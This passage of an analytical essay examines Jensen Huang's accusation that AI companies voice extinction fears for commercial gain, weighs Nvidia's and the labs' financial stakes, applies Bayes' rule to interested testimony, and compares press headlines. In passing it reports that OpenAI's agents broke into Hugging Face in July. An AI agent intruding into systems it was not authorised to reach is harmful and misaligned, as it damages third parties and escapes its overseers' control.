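Huang inferred a hidden motive because he couldn't see why people who build AI would say that it might kill everyone. Jacob Coxon had already openly given a reason for building it anyway, though possibly a bad one, in his resignation thread. He wrote that people at Anthropic trusted themselves to build superintelligence more responsibly than others would.

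### Earlier versions of the accusation

On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, Huang complained of "regulatory capture", in which regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot'* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, he argued that no company should ask a government for more regulation. He said the chief executives who did so had "clearly deeply conflicted" intentions because they were "advocating for themselves". But he said it would be "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely. PC Gamer quoted him worrying about officials who knew little about the technology and heard end-of-the-world scenarios from "PhDs of this and CEOs of that".

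By May, Huang was blaming vanity for warnings about AI. According to *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026), he said that some "people who are like me, CEOs" adopt a "God complex" when they get the job and soon believe they know everything. In the same interview, he said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to be helpful. This was a milder charge than the one he made to CBS, because someone with a God complex can be sincere.

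In July he told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations that would benefit them. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, he suggested a different commercial motive at a Goldman Sachs conference. He said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was "getting ready to launch some products". Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* quotes him asking, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" He was talking about fear of hacking, though the article connected his remarks with the week's argument about extinction.

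Four days later, at the All-In Summit, Huang called Coxon courageous, so he seems to suspect the executives more than the employees. A company might want both to hold back its competitors and to sell security software, but each motive needs its own evidence. The version he gave CBS is the hardest to check because he named neither the people nor the motive.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic could gain

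A rule can help the companies it restricts if it hurts their competitors more. Suppose a law required every AI developer to run safety tests costing $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but half of revenue for a start-up with $100 million. The large company might welcome the law even if the tests were useless. An agreement between the leading labs to slow down could also preserve their lead if it bound their challengers too.

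The details of a proposal can show whether it would have this effect. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and stressed that the bill's threshold left out smaller companies. A law that applies only to the largest developers is unlikely to crush start-ups. Anthropic's request for an antitrust waiver fits Huang's suspicion better, since it would mainly help established companies.

Anthropic also had shares to sell. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, Reuters reported that the company was discussing its planned share offering with Nvidia. According to Insider Monkey's *Nvidia’s Anthropic Investment*, Nvidia might become an anchor investor, which commits to buying a large block of shares to reassure other buyers. The offering could be one of the largest in history. Anthropic filed for it on 26 October.

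A warning that AI could overpower humanity may impress investors, because it implies that the product is extraordinarily capable. It may also put them off, because Amodei was asking for slower improvement in the product Anthropic's future shareholders would be investing in, and for rules that might delay its release. It is hard to tell whether the warnings raised or lowered the value of the shares, so the timing of the warnings is weak evidence of a sales campaign. The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). This reduces their potential personal gain, though the remaining 20% could still be worth a great deal.

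Huang's remark about cybersecurity has some basis too. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell tools that look for flaws in software, and customers who fear an attack are more likely to buy them. But the danger is also real, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Coxon wrote in his resignation thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." The statement proves little, since someone carrying out a stunt would say the same. His decision to quit before his Anthropic shares vested is more persuasive. He gained an enormous audience, which could help him later, but he could not have counted on that when he resigned.

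Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs, so they took a smaller risk. Still, Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and a company preparing to sell shares is unlikely to choose that as advertising. American courts use similar reasoning in one exception to the hearsay rule. If a witness is unavailable, a court may admit an earlier statement so damaging to his own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it.

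A commercial motive also can't explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Many of the worried researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey work at universities, and its results did not identify them. Commercial interests might help explain why warnings from frontier labs got so much attention in September 2026, but people outside the labs had held the same fears for years.

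Huang had made an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when he said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying this and called the claim an "outrageous lie". According to Fortune (2025), he said he wanted a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems. He pointed out that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety commitments that grow stricter as models become more capable, and that Anthropic hoped others would copy the policy. Anthropic also publishes much of its safety research, including work on how models reason internally.

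A company that wanted safety to be its private advantage would have kept that research secret. However, publishing it gives Anthropic a reputation for caution, which attracts customers and staff. Amodei's defence is good evidence that he doesn't want Anthropic to be the only safe company, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gains nothing from the warnings.

### Nvidia's interests

Huang's financial interest is larger and easier to measure. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Its data centre business, which sells AI chips and related equipment, brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of the total according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

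If a slowdown led customers to buy 10% less of this equipment, Nvidia would lose about $10.8 billion of revenue a quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for what it sells, was 74.8%, so it would lose about $8 billion of gross profit a quarter if that margin applied to the lost sales. Huang also owns roughly 3.5% of the company. His shares were worth around $175 billion at the market value of about $5 trillion that Boak reported in June, so a 10% fall in the share price would have cost him $17.5 billion.

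Nvidia also owns shares in many of its customers. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that its equity investments had reached $99 billion by September, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. About half of that was in private companies, many of which buy its chips. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in early 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who called Nvidia "double exposed". If the AI boom slows, the company could sell fewer chips while its investments lose value.

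Critics call these investments circular, because an AI company can take Nvidia's money and spend it on Nvidia's chips. Huang told the Goldman Sachs audience, "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in." He can't have meant this literally, since a hundredfold return on $99 billion would be $9.9 trillion, more than twenty years of Nvidia's revenue at the latest quarterly rate. He used a round number for emphasis, as he probably did when he said 0%.

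Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic complicate Huang's motives slightly. If new rules protected the two companies from competition, as Huang suspects they want, Nvidia's shares in them might become more valuable. He also risked the goodwill of two major customers by criticising people easily identified as their leaders. But Nvidia's data centre business brings in more revenue in one quarter than all its equity investments were worth in September, so its main interest is selling as many chips as possible.

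Huang can support safety work without harming that interest. Hong pointed out in October that full-speed development helps Nvidia sell chips, but that stronger defences against rogue AI agents would also increase demand for them. Huang told CBS that labs should give more computing power to safety, and part of Nvidia's new safety platform runs on the company's own processors. Nvidia could profit from almost any safety measure that uses more computing, but would lose from one that limited how much computing its customers used. Huang's position on AI policy closely matches these incentives.

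Nvidia released the platform eighteen days after Huang told the Goldman Sachs conference that companies were stirring up fear because they had products to launch. He then said that labs needed better containment and monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face had shown that they did. By his own reasoning, people should have been suspicious of this advice because Nvidia wanted to sell the tools, but that motive doesn't make the advice wrong.

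Nvidia also has an interest in the Chinese market. The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026), an opinion piece by Brian Phillips, accuses the AI industry of shaping economic stories for its own benefit. Phillips notes that American AI leaders describe China as an existential threat, while Nvidia was selling chips to firms in Singapore and Malaysia that smuggled them into China or rented them to Chinese companies. When Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, it said it was cooperating with government investigations and that a new committee of independent directors would oversee its compliance with trade rules.

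Phillips directed the argument at the labs as well as at Nvidia. He quoted Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, who said that the best Chinese models were eight to ten months behind American ones and that no Chinese model had ever been trained on Chinese chips. If Chinese labs depend so heavily on American hardware, the United States could slow them by enforcing its export ban, and American labs would have less reason to rush. Buchanan's "never" is too strong, since the Chinese companies iFlytek and Zhipu have announced models trained on Huawei's chips. But his broader point weakens the argument that American labs must race China, which is useful to both the labs and Nvidia.

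Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios after the Goldman Sachs conference that Huang was "talking his own book", meaning promoting his own investments, but he also thought Huang was "genuinely a techno-optimist". Huang has spent decades betting on faster computing, and he was right when many investors were wrong. Someone with that history could easily be optimistic about AI without thinking about next quarter's sales. Gordon added that Huang would be more credible if he acknowledged other people's fears and explained why they should worry less.

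### How much an interest should count

People with an interest in a claim have a reason to make it whether or not it is true, so their statement is weaker evidence. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much weaker.

Suppose an independent engineer would call a new AI system safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were dangerous. A verdict of "safe" is then 4.5 times as likely if the system is safe, so it multiplies the odds of safety by 4.5. Someone who had thought the chances were even would be 82% confident that the system is safe after hearing the verdict.

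Suppose a chip seller would call AI safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. Hearing the seller call it safe would multiply the odds that it is safe by only 1.1, raising a listener's confidence from 50% to about 52%. These figures are invented, but they show why Huang's strong financial interest makes his claim nearly worthless as evidence that AI is safe, without making it a reason to think AI is more dangerous.

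An admission is stronger evidence when it comes from someone with a stake in denying it than when it comes from an independent person. In the same example, the seller would admit to a danger 1% of the time if the system were safe and 10% of the time if it were not, so an admission would make the listener about 91% confident that the system was dangerous. Huang's statements that safety concerns are legitimate and that labs need more secure test environments therefore deserve more weight than his reassurance about 2030.

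The same reasoning applies to the labs. If Anthropic profits from fear, people should discount its warnings and give more weight to reassurances from its staff, such as Hubinger's statement that the risk from current models was low. If the warnings cost Anthropic money, people should take them more seriously. Since the effect on its finances is unclear, it would be unwise to dismiss the warnings or to treat them as admissions against its own interest.

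People can examine an argument without trusting the speaker, which they can't do with testimony. A speaker's motives may be a good reason to check an argument more carefully, but they can't refute it. Huang was right that Hinton's advice about radiologists turned out badly, however much Huang gains from selling AI chips. The accuracy of Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack likewise doesn't depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

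Motives matter more here because neither Huang nor Hubinger published a calculation that others could check, so anyone who accepts Huang's 0% or Hubinger's 10% is mainly trusting the man who gave it. Huang runs a company with a stake in the debate, and Hubinger works for one. Estimates from people outside both industries, such as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, are more useful, though they also have weaknesses.

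Slashdot readers turned Huang's accusation back on him in January. One paraphrased his complaint as "It's not helpful to me to deny me more money." Another pointed out that Huang, himself a chief executive, had described chief executives as conflicted, and suggested believing him. Both comments are fair replies to an attack on motives, but they don't address his claim in the same interview that pessimism discourages the investment that would make AI safer.

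### How the press covered the CBS interview

Most early coverage repeated the 0% claim without judging it. The clearest exception was Dina, who wrote in a subheading in The Next Web that going as fast as possible and never shipping a product before it is ready were "two different claims".

Two outlets made fun of the deadline. The summary beneath Shilov's headline in Tom's Hardware reads in full, "What about by 2031?" TMZ's *Nvidia CEO Claims There's A '0% Chance' World Will End From A.I* (2026) reported that there was absolutely no chance of an apocalypse, "at least not in the next 4 years". There is a serious point behind both jokes, because Huang's claim covers only a short period and forecasters' estimates of the risk rise steeply after it.

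The New York Post's coverage was slightly more favourable to Huang. In the headline quoted by Hussein (2026) in *There's a '0% chance' AI will end the world by 2030*, Huang "assures" readers of this, which suggests that he is in a position to know. The Post also ran two of his remarks together as "Scaring people is unnecessary. It is irresponsible." In Hong's longer quotation, "It is irresponsible" comes directly before Huang's admission that he didn't know the motives of the people he was criticising.

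Toyo Keizai's *フアンCEOは不安を否定…｢世界の終わりになる可能性は0%だ｣エヌビディアCEOがAIによる人類絶滅リスクを完全否定* (2026), a Japanese version of Bloomberg's report, left the year out of its headline and summary. According to the headline, Huang completely denied the risk of AI causing human extinction. Someone who read only the headline and summary would think he had ruled out extinction for all time, a much bolder claim than the one he made.

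The table classifies ten articles from the first four days by their headlines and summaries, or by the opening where there was no summary.

| Outlet | Date | Emphasis | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | 18 September | develop AI "as fast as we can" | plain |
| The Next Web (Dina) | 19 September | change from his earlier advice | critical |
| IANS | 19 September | zero risk by 2030 | plain |
| Toyo Keizai | 20 September | complete denial of extinction risk | plain |
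| Tom's Hardware (Shilov) | 20 September | zero risk, speed and regulation | teasing |
| New York Post (Hussein) | 20 September | Huang "assures" readers | mildly approving |
| TMZ | 20 September | no apocalypse for four years | teasing |
| CBS News | 20 September | warnings irresponsible and unscientific | plain |
| Fox Business (Revell) | 21 September | zero risk, existing laws | plain |
| Fortune (Hong) | 21 September | "ulterior reasons" | plain |

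Six of the ten were plain reports, two were teasing, one was critical and one was mildly approving. None openly argued that Huang was right. The sample is too small and too weighted towards technology and business news to show what the press as a whole thought. The plain reports helped Huang by presenting his 0% estimate to millions of people without telling them that forecasters rarely give a probability of zero.

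The outlets differed more in how they handled Huang's condition about safety. Fortune quoted him saying that companies should go "not faster than we should" and that compromising safety "can't happen". IANS paraphrased him as saying that firms should not release systems that weren't ready or safe. Only The Next Web, of the ten outlets, mentioned the condition in a headline or summary. The nine that didn't included CBS, Tom's Hardware, Fox Business, TMZ, Toyo Keizai and the New York Post.

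The omission of Huang's rule on product safety matters most for CBS's first article and for Tom's Hardware, because both quoted his call for speed in their headlines. Tom's Hardware included "irrespective of anyone else", which sounds reckless without that condition. The other headlines were about the end of the world, so the omission distorted them less.

Later coverage turned to Huang's interview with Klein. Scribner at Axios wrote that he "unloads" on doomsday fears, and Ruberry at Semafor that he "dismisses" them as a "distraction". Both were straightforward reports of Huang's increasingly combative stance. By 4 October, Fortune was calling him the "biggest foil" to AI pessimism. That article stated that faster development helps Nvidia sell chips, but it also introduced an error. Hong wrote, or at least implied, that Huang had called Altman and Amodei irresponsible by name, although two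 weeks earlier Hong had quoted him criticising only unnamed people.
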